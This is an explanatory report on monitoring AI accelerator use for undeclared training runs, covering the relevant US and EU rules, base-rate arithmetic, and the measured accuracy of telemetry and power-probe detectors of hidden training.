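# Alert design for AI compute monitoring when nearly every alert is innocent

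## What compute monitoring looks for and who receives the alerts

Compute monitoring means observing how people use AI chips in order to find prohibited or undeclared activity. These chips, called accelerators, are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that do the bulk of the arithmetic in modern AI. Developers need them for both training, the long computation in which a model learns from data, and inference, which means running the finished model for users. Either job is called a workload. A detector measures some trace of a workload, such as its electricity use or the traffic between its chips, and raises an alert when the trace matches a pattern of interest. An alert means only that somebody should take a look. Violations are rare, so most alerts will concern customers who have done nothing wrong.

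Compute monitoring watches chips rather than the data, code and skilled people that AI also needs. Data and code are easy to copy and leave little trace. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that hardware is different because a few companies supply it, outsiders can detect it, an owner can refuse access to it, and anyone with the records can count how much of it a customer used. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Most developers cannot afford to build data centres on that scale, so they rent from a cloud provider. Renting gives a government finer control than selling, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported one.

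The number of operations a customer could have performed is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the time in use and the fraction of peak speed that real jobs achieve. The best-known legal threshold is 10^26 operations for one training run. Heim and colleagues equate this to around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak. That looks somewhat high, because an H100's rated peak of about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training gives about 38,000. By either estimate, a customer would need tens of thousands of chips for about three months, and few customers use that many.

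Some leading AI companies own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the firms that do. Heim and colleagues want internal use to count like any other use, so that a company cannot avoid monitoring by saying it isn't a customer. But an alert within such a company would still go to a colleague of the people who triggered it.

### What counts as a violation

Most writing on the subject is about undeclared large training runs. A regime requires developers to notify the government of runs above a set threshold, and a developer who fails to do so commits an offence, although the training itself may be lawful. Heim and colleagues expected frontier-scale training in 2024 to have a recognisable signature: tens of thousands of accelerators in fairly constant use, regular patterns of communication between machines, and little traffic with the outside internet.

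The obvious way to evade a threshold is structuring, a banking term for splitting one transaction into several so that none triggers an automatic report. A developer can do the same by training a model partway with one provider and continuing with another, so that neither provider's total reaches the limit. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer working at the speed of a reportable run stands out before the total reaches the limit. This helps against a developer who moves a full-sized run from site to site, but much less against one who spreads the run over several sites at once, which lowers the rate at each. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists spreading a run over several sites among the ways to disguise it.

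When barred customers rent chips, the customer's identity is what matters. Tan describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 chips at a Japanese provider. Both arrangements were legal at the time. INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one, so a detector built to find frontier training would have missed it. Ownership records are the useful evidence in such cases, but customers can use shell companies and virtual private networks to hide their identity.

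Thieves can steal computing time by breaking into a paying customer's account and running jobs on it, often to mine cryptocurrency. The provider's records then point to the victim. A detector may correctly flag a problem with the account even though the account holder is innocent, which matters a good deal if the next step is to suspend the customer.

### Who is watching, and what they can see

The cloud provider has the best view. Heim and colleagues describe it as an intermediary between developers and the state, comparable to a bank or an airline, with four possible roles: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them. They also sort the provider's evidence by how easily a customer can falsify it:

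- Names, addresses, card details and internet addresses are already on file, and customers can fake much of this.
- Billing records show what hardware a customer had and for how many hours. The provider generates them, so a customer can hardly alter them.
- Power draw and network traffic across a cluster, and telemetry from individual machines (how busy each chip is, how fast it reads its memory), indicate the kind of work. Customers can disguise these, probably at some cost in speed.
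- Code and data would settle most questions, but providers typically cannot inspect them, by design.

So a provider can often tell that a customer is training something large without learning what it is. In six interviews with commercial providers, Heim and colleagues heard that companies often already collect cluster and machine telemetry to improve their services. Tan reports that providers generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly to protect customers' privacy, though they have the technical means. Together, these accounts suggest that much of the data exists but that hardly any providers search it for violations.

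A national regulator sees mostly what providers pass on, but it can compare records from several providers, which no single provider can do, and add declarations and intelligence of its own. Egan and Heim designed their proposal around this reporting from providers to the regulator. They borrow "know your customer" from banking, where banks must establish who their clients really are. Under their scheme, the US government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it as training methods improve. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matches a government profile of high risk. The Department of Commerce would build the staff to run the scheme, and diplomats would try to persuade other countries to take part, since customers could otherwise move abroad. The threshold would largely protect ordinary users, because customers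 below it would never enter the scheme. It would also give some customers a reason to split their work to stay below it, known as structuring, and Egan and Heim accept that providers would have to cooperate to limit evasion.

The treaty inspector is still hypothetical, as no agreement between states provides for inspections of AI data centres. An inspector would deal with a government that owns or shelters the facility, and could not count on honest billing records. The inspector would have to rely on what an outsider can measure or demand to see: the electricity going into the building, the number and type of chips inside, and perhaps telemetry that the host hands over and may have altered. Heim and colleagues cite researchers who classified computing workloads from power draw alone, although they did so on research systems and not against a state trying to hide its activity.

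### One alert from detector to authority

Suppose a country requires developers to declare training runs above 10^26 operations. A customer there rents 8,000 H100s for 30 days and declares that it will use them for inference. Two days in, the chips are running at a constant high load, the machines are exchanging data in a regular rhythm, and almost no data is going out to the internet. Inference for the public normally has incoming requests and outgoing answers, with busy and quiet hours. The detector raises an alert because its classification of the workload conflicts with the declaration.

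The alert goes first to a reviewer at the provider, who opens the billing record. Even if every chip ran at peak speed all month, the total would be about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so this job cannot be a reportable run by itself. The reviewer writes to the customer, whose engineers explain that they are using a gap in demand to retrain a model. The customer should have updated the declaration. In most such cases the reviewer would rightly close the file here.

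The same company could still hold five or six contracts like this one with other providers, which the regulator can check but the reviewer cannot. If the reviewer passes the case on, an official can compare records across providers, and a set of matching contracts would justify investigating the developer. Sanctions become relevant only at that point. In the scheme of Heim and colleagues, they range from a fine or a smaller allocation of chips to stopping the workload or closing the account. Heim and colleagues insist on keeping verification and enforcement separate, so a provider can report a violation without cutting off the customer, and can also act on police intelligence when its own detectors have found nothing.

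### The law in December 2026

Very little of this chain is compulsory. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also directed the Department of Commerce to draft rules requiring cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report their large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share that information with the government.

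The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that position considerably. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Data centres and chip exporters must also carry out "robust due diligence"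 on their customers, including indirect ownership.

The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to the combined total across linked data centres as well as to the total within one, which rules out the simplest way of avoiding it, splitting chips between linked sites. An H100 rates at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, a tiny fraction of what a 10^26 run needs. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

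All this applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. Tan points out that a sale to a US company operating in the United States is not covered, so a provider that rents out chips from a building in Virginia appears to face no more customer checks than it did in June. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government close that gap by extending export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes a Senate text limited to rented infrastructure and to customers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) also makes customer checks a licence condition by requiring Chinese buyers of certain chips to screen out unauthorised remote users.

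Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations. The Act does not make cloud providers look for such runs.

### Four outcomes and three rates

These legal details determine which alerts are correct. An unreported run of 10^26 operations broke a federal rule in 2024 but not in February 2025, even though it would draw the same power on both dates. Under the November rule, a Chinese retailer's access to rented chips needs no licence if the chips run a commercial recommender system, which suggests products to shoppers, but may need one if they train a language model. Because most AI training is lawful, detecting training is not enough to identify a violation.

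To keep the two apart, fix the monitored unit (here a customer, though it could be a job, a chip or a building) and ask of each one whether it is a violation and whether it raised an alert. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, 20 of them violators:

| | Violation | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit: 18 | False positive: 49 |
| **No alert** | Miss: 2 | Correct silence: 931 |

The detection rate is the share of violations that raise an alert, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent customers who raise one, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real violations, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, but a false positive rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of alerts are right. Bayes' rule connects the two figures, but it also requires the base rate, the share of customers who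 are violators, which is 2% in this example and probably lower in practice.

Even a detector that recognised training perfectly, which no real classifier does, would raise many false alerts. If 200 of the 1,000 customers train models, including all 20 violators, it would raise 200 alerts, 180 of them for customers who are training lawfully. As a detector of violations, it would have a false positive rate of 18% and a precision of 10%. Improving the classifier would not remove those 180 alerts. Removing them requires information from outside the telemetry about who the customer is and what they have declared or are licensed to do.

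## The base rate and the share of alerts that are right

In the example of 1,000 customers, 27% of the alerts were right, but that figure depended on 20 of the customers being violators. If the same detector, with its detection rate of 90% and false positive rate of 5%, watches 100,000 customers of whom 100 are violators, the base rate falls from 2% to 0.1%. The detector then raises 90 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones (5% of the 99,900 innocent customers), so only 1.8% of the 5,085 alerts are right. The share falls because there are far more innocent customers for each violator, even though the detector is just as accurate as before.

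### Bayes' rule

The same calculation works for any numbers. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Of all monitored units, a share b × d are violations that raise an alert, and a share (1 − b) × f are innocent units that raise one. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the general rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For rare violations it is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 2% means 2 violators for every 98 innocent customers, or odds of 1 to 49. Dividing the share of correct alerts by the share of false ones gives the odds after an alert:

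posterior odds = prior odds × (d / f)

The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a violator is to trigger an alert than an innocent unit. For this detector it is 90 / 5, or 18. An alert turns odds of 1 to 49 into 18 to 49, a probability of 27%, and odds of 1 to 999 into 18 to 999, a probability of 1.8%.

The odds form is useful because it separates the detector's performance from the base rate in the population. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* describes a prenatal test for chromosomal abnormalities. Among 20-year-old mothers, where the condition affects 1 pregnancy in 1,000, 2% of positive results are correct. Among 42-year-olds, where it affects 1 in 38, 34% are correct. In both groups, a positive result multiplies the odds of the condition by about 20.

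### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the detector's error rates alone and ignoring how common violations are. It usually involves confusing the chance that a violator triggers an alert with the chance that an alert comes from a violator. In the example above, someone making this mistake would hear that the detector catches 90% of violators and conclude that a flagged customer is 90% likely to be a violator, when the actual chance is 1.8%.

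*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people, so a positive result means about a 1% chance of disease.

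Training does not reliably prevent people from confusing precision with the detection rate. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that clinicians often make this mistake, and that in earlier experiments they answered correctly only about 10% of the time when given conditional probabilities. Counts of people are easier to reason with, and *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* supports drawing them as a branching tree.

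Security researchers make the same mistake. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) surveyed researchers who had written leading papers in the field, and 77% of those who replied agreed that the base rate fallacy occurs frequently in security research. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They only later traced the excess to the base rate.

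### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

An intrusion detector is software that searches a computer system's activity for break-ins. Axelsson wanted to know how rarely a detector must raise false alarms to be usable. He had no figures on how often break-ins happen, so he imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who had other duties. The site would log about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each describing one action on a computer. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting an average of 10 records, which he estimated from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in logs. Intrusions would therefore affect 20 of the 1,000,000 records, giving prior odds of about 1 to 50,000.

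If the detector catches every intrusion, its likelihood ratio is 1 / f, where f is the false positive rate. A ratio of 50,000 brings the odds to even. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the odds are 2 to 1, so about two-thirds of alarms are right. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision at the same false positive rate is 58%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is only about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson grouped each day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so that rate produces 100 false alarms a day, compared with two real ones.

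The requirement of 1 in 100,000 also depends on how many false alarms a person will put up with. In the fuller journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson says that nobody had run experiments on this with security staff. He relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, and concluded that most people would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. He also compared his requirement with published test results. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false positive rates at least ten times too high, and some a thousand times. The best of those that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, though on test data that may not have resembled a working network.

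Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but the inputs can be challenged. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and he treated all intrusions as equally easy to detect. The more serious objection is that nothing about a break-in makes ten audit records the natural unit to count. He conceded that he had "somewhat skirted the issue".

*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) reports the criticism in more detail. A detector can discard most network traffic by its type before any difficult analysis, so it makes far fewer doubtful decisions and can tolerate a higher error rate on each. McHugh partly accepted this, and argued that the right denominator for the false alarm rate is the number of times the detector reached a decision. DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of this work, had set a target of 0.1% for false alarms, and McHugh complained that it had not specified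 the denominator.

The false positive rate a detector can be allowed depends on whether it is counted by user or by event. Suppose Axelsson's site has 24 users and the two intrusions involve two of them. For half the alarms to be right, the detector can raise two false alarms a day. That is a rate of 9% among the 22 innocent users, or 1 in 50,000 over the day's 100,000 events. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 4,000 but describe the same daily workload. The figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore means nothing without its unit, but Axelsson's main conclusion that false alarms have to be about as rare as real intrusions still holds.

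Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise with network packets, the small units in which data travels. For 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day and a false positive rate of 0.37%, he calculated about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. No real team would examine packets one by one, so this is better evidence about the choice of unit than about staffing. More worryingly, he also found that false positive rates had fallen by at most a factor of ten in the nearly twenty years since Axelsson wrote, while traffic had grown by much more.

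*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports a precision of 80.1% on 1,088 alerts that customers graded. The detector can reach this precision because it looks for missing pieces of incidents already under investigation, where the base rate of malicious activity is far higher than in a raw log.

### A million workloads declared as inference

Suppose customers have declared 1,000,000 workloads as inference, and a few of them hide training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a detection rate of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.06%. This example assumes both rates hold for a single decision about each workload.

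If 1 in 1,000 of a million workloads hides training, the detector catches 989 of the 1,000 violations. It also flags 3.06% of the 999,000 honest workloads, or 30,569. Of the roughly 31,600 alerts, 3.1% are right. If only 1 workload in 100,000 hides training, the detector will probably catch all 10 violations, but it will also raise about 30,600 false alerts, so about 1 alert in 3,100 is right.

In its own test, this detector had a precision of 97.4%. The reason is that 867 of the 1,404 runs in the test corpus were training, so the odds were already 1.6 to 1 before the detector had measured anything. Its likelihood ratio is 98.9 / 3.06, or about 32. Multiplying the two gives odds of 52 to 1, or 98%. (The published figure counts 30-second windows instead of whole runs, so a small difference is to be expected.)

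Researchers can reasonably fill a test with training runs, since they need many of them to measure the detection rate. But the precision they measure will not hold in a data centre where hidden training is rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* gives the same warning about test sets that over-represent the rare class, and Erbacher cites an intrusion data set in which 40% of the cases were attacks.

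How low would the false positive rate have to be for half the alerts to be right? Correct and false alerts must then be equally numerous, so b × d = (1 − b) × f, which rearranges to

f = d × b / (1 − b)

When violations are rare and the detector catches nearly all of them, half of its alerts will be right if its false positive rate roughly equals the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.099%, about 31 times lower than its current rate. At 1 in 100,000, it would need 0.00099%, about 3,100 times lower.

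A newer detector helps, but most of its alerts would still be false at low base rates. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports false positive rates of 0.6% while a chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle, with at least 99.9% detection. These rates give likelihood ratios of about 170 and 1,000. With the ratio of 170, which is more relevant for inference, precision would be 14% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.2% at 1 in 100,000.

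Showing that a detector meets the stricter target, a false-alert rate under 1 in 100,000, would take about 300,000 independent innocent workloads with no false alerts. If n such workloads produce no false alerts, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Catching the last few violations would hardly improve precision. Raising the detection rate from 98.9% to 100% increases the likelihood ratio by about 1%, whereas halving the false positive rate doubles it. Gu, Fogla and colleagues make a similar comparison in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*. They score detectors from 0 to 1 by how much of the uncertainty about intrusions the alerts remove. Their example has a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detector that misses 10% of intrusions and flags 10% of normal events. Cutting the false positives tenfold raised its score from 0.14 to 0.31, while cutting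 the misses tenfold raised it only to 0.18.

### Where a base rate could come from

Both base rates in the example are invented, because nobody has publicly confirmed a case of training hidden inside declared inference. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that violations are rare, since hardly anyone has been looking for them.

Random audits would be the most direct way to estimate the base rate. An inspector would choose workloads at random, whether or not they had raised an alert, and examine each one closely enough to determine whether it was a violation. By the same 3 / n rule, 3,000 audits that found no violations would rule out a base rate above 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 such audits, which is probably more than anyone would pay for, so audits could show that violations are uncommon but not whether they are rare or extremely rare.

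It is hard to estimate the base rate from the number of alerts. With the detector above, 3.16% of workloads would raise an alert if the base rate were 1 in 1,000, and 3.06% if it were 1 in 100,000. To tell these apart, a provider would have to know the false positive rate on its own customers to within less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a rate measured on a laboratory's test corpus is a poor guide to that.

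*Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) calls a ratio of 1 malicious example to 10,000 harmless ones common in security data. Hidden training may be more or less common than malware, though, and figures borrowed from other fields often count the wrong thing. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that find invented references in academic papers, runs into this problem. One count found invented references in 53 of 4,841 papers at a large AI conference, but the tools judge single references, and a much smaller share of those are invented. Similarly, one developer caught hiding training might account for a single workload or for thousands.

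That leaves expert judgement, which has a poor record even where good data exist. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* asked 414 doctors how likely certain diseases were before any test. Their median answer for breast cancer was 10%, against 0.2% in the medical evidence, and for cervical cancer 5%, against 0.01%. Doctors eventually learn which of their patients were ill, but experts on compute monitoring have had no such feedback, so it would not be surprising if their estimates were wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

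The sensible response is to give results over a range. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, plot precision for base rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, partly because intruders can change the base rate by attacking more or less often. Over the same range, the detector of Rahman and Tajdari would perform as follows on 1,000,000 workloads:

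| Base rate | Violations caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | False positive rate needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,890 | 30,294 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 989 | 30,569 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 30,597 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 10,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 30,600 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 101,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 30,600 | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 1,010,000 |

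Precision varies by a factor of more than 7,000 over this range of base rates, so a single value would be misleading. But the number of false alerts barely changes, so a provider that knows its false positive rate can work out how many reviewers it needs without knowing the base rate.

The ranking of detectors by precision doesn't depend on the base rate either, because the detector with the higher likelihood ratio always has the higher precision. *HALLMARK* makes this point with two language models that check references. At a base rate of 2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 9.3% and GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, although Gemini caught fewer of the invented references.

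A regulator can also raise the base rate by monitoring fewer workloads. Suppose all 10 violations in a million workloads are among the 10,000 largest, because nobody can hide enough training to matter in a smaller one. Monitoring only those 10,000 would raise the base rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and precision from 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 32, with the same detector. But violators may then move to the unmonitored workloads.

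### What a low-precision alert is still worth

A precision of 3.1% is low, but it is about thirty times the 0.1% chance of a violation before the alert. The 31,600 flagged workloads include 989 of the 1,000 violations, while a random sample of the same size would include about 32. Only 11 violations remain among the 968,000 workloads with no alert, or about 1 in 88,000.

Whether the reviews are worth the time depends on how much harm a missed violation would do. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, finding one violation takes 32 reviews, and at 1 in 100,000 it takes about 3,100. If a review takes an hour, that is less than a working week in the first case and about a year and a half of one person's time in the second. A year and a half might be acceptable for finding a hidden frontier training run, but hardly for finding a minor breach of contract. Cárdenas and colleagues similarly conclude that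 when attacks on a computer network are rare, a detector is worth using only if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. They give the example of a government network where an undetected intrusion would be unacceptable and there are enough staff to sort through the alarms.

Maximising precision alone is also dangerous. As Cárdenas and colleagues point out, precision is highest when the false positive rate falls to zero, even if the detection rate falls to zero with it. A detector that raised one alert a year, for the most blatant case, could have perfect precision and miss nearly everything. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* describes a commercial pressure to favour precision, because customers notice false alarms but nobody can count the attacks that a product missed. The researchers who built the detector for malicious commands accepted more false positives and had analysts sort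 through them, which is reasonable only while the analysts can keep up.

Medicine handles weak first tests by following them with better ones. *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* found that all positive results were correct in 15 studies, while in 11 others the share that were correct ranged from 4% to 95%. The disease is so rare that a few false positives can sharply lower that share. Some programmes run second and third tests on the same dried blood spot, which removes some false positives before anyone has to take a new sample from the baby.

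The odds form shows how much more evidence a compute alert would need. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the first alert leaves the odds of a violation at about 1 to 31, and a second, independent piece of evidence with the same likelihood ratio of 32 would make them roughly even. At 1 in 100,000, three such pieces of evidence together would leave the chance of a violation at only about one in four. These figures assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. A similar classifier run on the same telemetry would add much less, because whatever made an innocent workload look like training the first time would probably do so again.

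## How accurate detectors of hidden training are

The 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false positive rate in the million-workload example come from a laboratory test in which most of the runs were training. Whether a provider would see the same rates depends on how much training and inference differ in sensor readings, and on how many kinds of innocent work the researchers tried.

### What training does to a chip

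Training and inference both pass data forward through the model's layers to produce an output. Only in training does the chip then work backward through the layers to calculate how each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text needs about three times the energy of running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a physical constraint that no developer can remove without giving up training.

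Each training step ends with an optimiser update, which changes the parameters. The update needs little arithmetic but moves a lot of data in and out of memory, so the processor is idle for much of that time and the chip's current drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this drop distinguishes training more clearly than any other phase. Training also uses more memory because the chip must store a proposed change for every parameter it adjusts.

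When many chips train one model together, they must combine their results before starting the next step. Their power draw is high while they compute and falls by about 30% while they exchange data, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) searches for this rhythm in simulated power readings for a whole facility.

Inference with a language model has two phases. The chip first processes the user's prompt, which takes heavy arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which mostly involves fetching data from memory. Generating text therefore looks quite different from training. A busy server also adds and drops requests at every step, so its power draw has no steady rhythm.

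Reading prompts is hard to distinguish from training because a chip working through long prompts does much the same arithmetic as the forward pass in training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured how many operations each performed per byte fetched from memory. For 101 of them (35.3%), this ratio fell within the range for training. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the share on an ordinary cluster would probably be lower, but a detector that relied on this measure alone would still raise too many false alerts. Practical detectors track how several measurements change over time.

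### Nine counters read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia's chips already maintain. They measure the load on the processor and on the memory, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out over the link to the host computer. Reading them once a second does not slow the job down, and the readings contain none of the customer's model or data.

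The software cuts the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 statistics for each, such as the average power, how much it varies and whether it repeats at regular intervals. A random forest, in this case a set of 400 decision trees, then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics and votes for an answer. The votes give a probability that the window shows training, and the detector flags the window if that probability is above a threshold. The two published rates are for a single threshold. A provider could raise it to get fewer false alerts, but the detector would then miss more training.

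The 1,404 runs in the test corpus cover nine chip models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200. Besides the 867 training runs, there are 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, including scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The runs took about 117 chip-hours in total, an average of five minutes each. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested the forest on each group after training it on only the other four. They kept all the windows from a run in the same group, so the forest was never tested on one part of a run after training on another.

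New hardware seems to lower accuracy very little. When Rahman and Tajdari left one model of chip out of the training data and tested the forest on it, accuracy was at least 99.4%. Unfamiliar software is harder to classify, and a forest trained only on undisguised work classified a new undisguised workload correctly 97.6% of the time on average. Both this detector and Gargiulo and Kulp's catch disguised training less often, and in the hardest cases they catch it less than half the time.

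Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised workloads run on any chip in the corpus. None of the inference or other non-training runs was disguised, so this should mean no false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the false positive rate of 3.06%. The 3.06% rate is the safer one to plan with.

### A probe on the power cable

Whoever controls a machine's software could falsify the readings from its chip counters. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measuring the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work: 510 of training and 170 of inference, covering 17 families of open models, and 250 of computing unrelated to AI. Another random forest sorted these recordings with 97% accuracy, even for model families it had not learned from.

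With 97% accuracy, the forest could have a false positive rate above or below 3%. It chooses between training, inference and non-AI work, so mistaking inference for a physics calculation counts as an error but would not raise a false alert. The forest got about 3% of 930 recordings wrong, or roughly 30. If it mistook innocent work for training in all 30, the false positive rate would be 30 out of the 420 innocent recordings, or about 7%. If it did so in none of them, the rate would be zero.

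Gargiulo and Kulp do not report a total false positive rate, but their appendix reports how much one added rule increased it. The rule relabels a recording as training if it detects the momentary fall in current during an optimiser update. They first set the rule's threshold so that it mislabelled none of their innocent recordings, which guaranteed that it added no false positives on those recordings. They then ran a sounder test, setting the threshold on some of the recordings and measuring false positives on the others. The rule now added 0.6, 2.5 or 1.4 percentage points to the false positive rate, depending on how they had trained and tested the forest. For a provider with a million innocent workloads, an increase of 2.5 points would mean 25,000 more false alerts.

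Their inference recordings cover only chips processing prompts and omit text generation, which is a large part of what inference chips do.

Kimpson has since tried the method on new recordings, made with a similar probe on an H200. He fitted two forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's data, one using only their undisguised recordings and the other using their disguised training as well. Neither forest flagged any text generation as training, even though the data they were fitted to contained no text generation. The first forest flagged 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows, and the second flagged all of them. Adding disguised training to the second forest's data apparently made it classify ordinary prompt reading as training too.

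All 170 of those windows came from one run of one small model, so the 100% can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. Kimpson's equipment also took only 200,000 measurements a second, and the method reached only 91% accuracy even on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings. But when Gargiulo and Kulp thinned out their data to a similar rate, they lost no more than about two points, so the slower sampling explains only part of the drop. Still, in Kimpson's recordings, the forest trained on examples of disguised training failed completely on an ordinary workload, while the other forest was mostly right. Kimpson points out that nothing in either forest shows beforehand which outcome to expect.

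### The rule of three

Suppose a detector makes no mistakes at all on n innocent samples. Its true false positive rate, f, could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. The chance of getting through n independent samples without a mistake is (1 − f)^n, which is close to e^(−nf) when f is small. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−nf) = 0.05, so nf = 3.0 and f = 3 / n

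This is the rule of three, which gave the 95% bounds on random audits in the previous section. If the detector makes one mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Rahman and Tajdari tested 537 runs that were not training. Even if their detector had classified all of them correctly, they could have shown only that its false positive rate was below 0.56% (3/537). At that rate, a million innocent workloads could produce 5,600 false alerts. A perfect score on Gargiulo and Kulp's 420 innocent recordings would give a bound of 0.71%.

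If 1 workload in 5,000 were a violation, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.02% for half its alerts to be right. Demonstrating a rate that low would take 15,000 innocent workloads with no false alerts, or nearly 24,000 with one. No published test of a training detector has used close to that many innocent workloads.

The rule of three also applies to false alarms per hour. Kimpson ran a monitor that compares a chip's current with recordings of its declared work, and it raised no false alarms in 28.5 minutes of text generation. The test was so short that the upper bound is still 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day from a single chip. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.35 hours in which the chip was idle. The upper bound for the idle test is 0.6 an hour, which is lower despite the false alarm because the test was much longer.

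### Windows from the same run are not independent

The rule of three requires independent samples, but most of the samples in these studies are not independent. Rahman and Tajdari calculated their rates from 26,496 windows, which came from only 1,396 runs, about 19 per run. A new 30-second window starts every 15 seconds, so most readings appear in two windows. An innocent program that looks like training in one window will probably look like training in the next.

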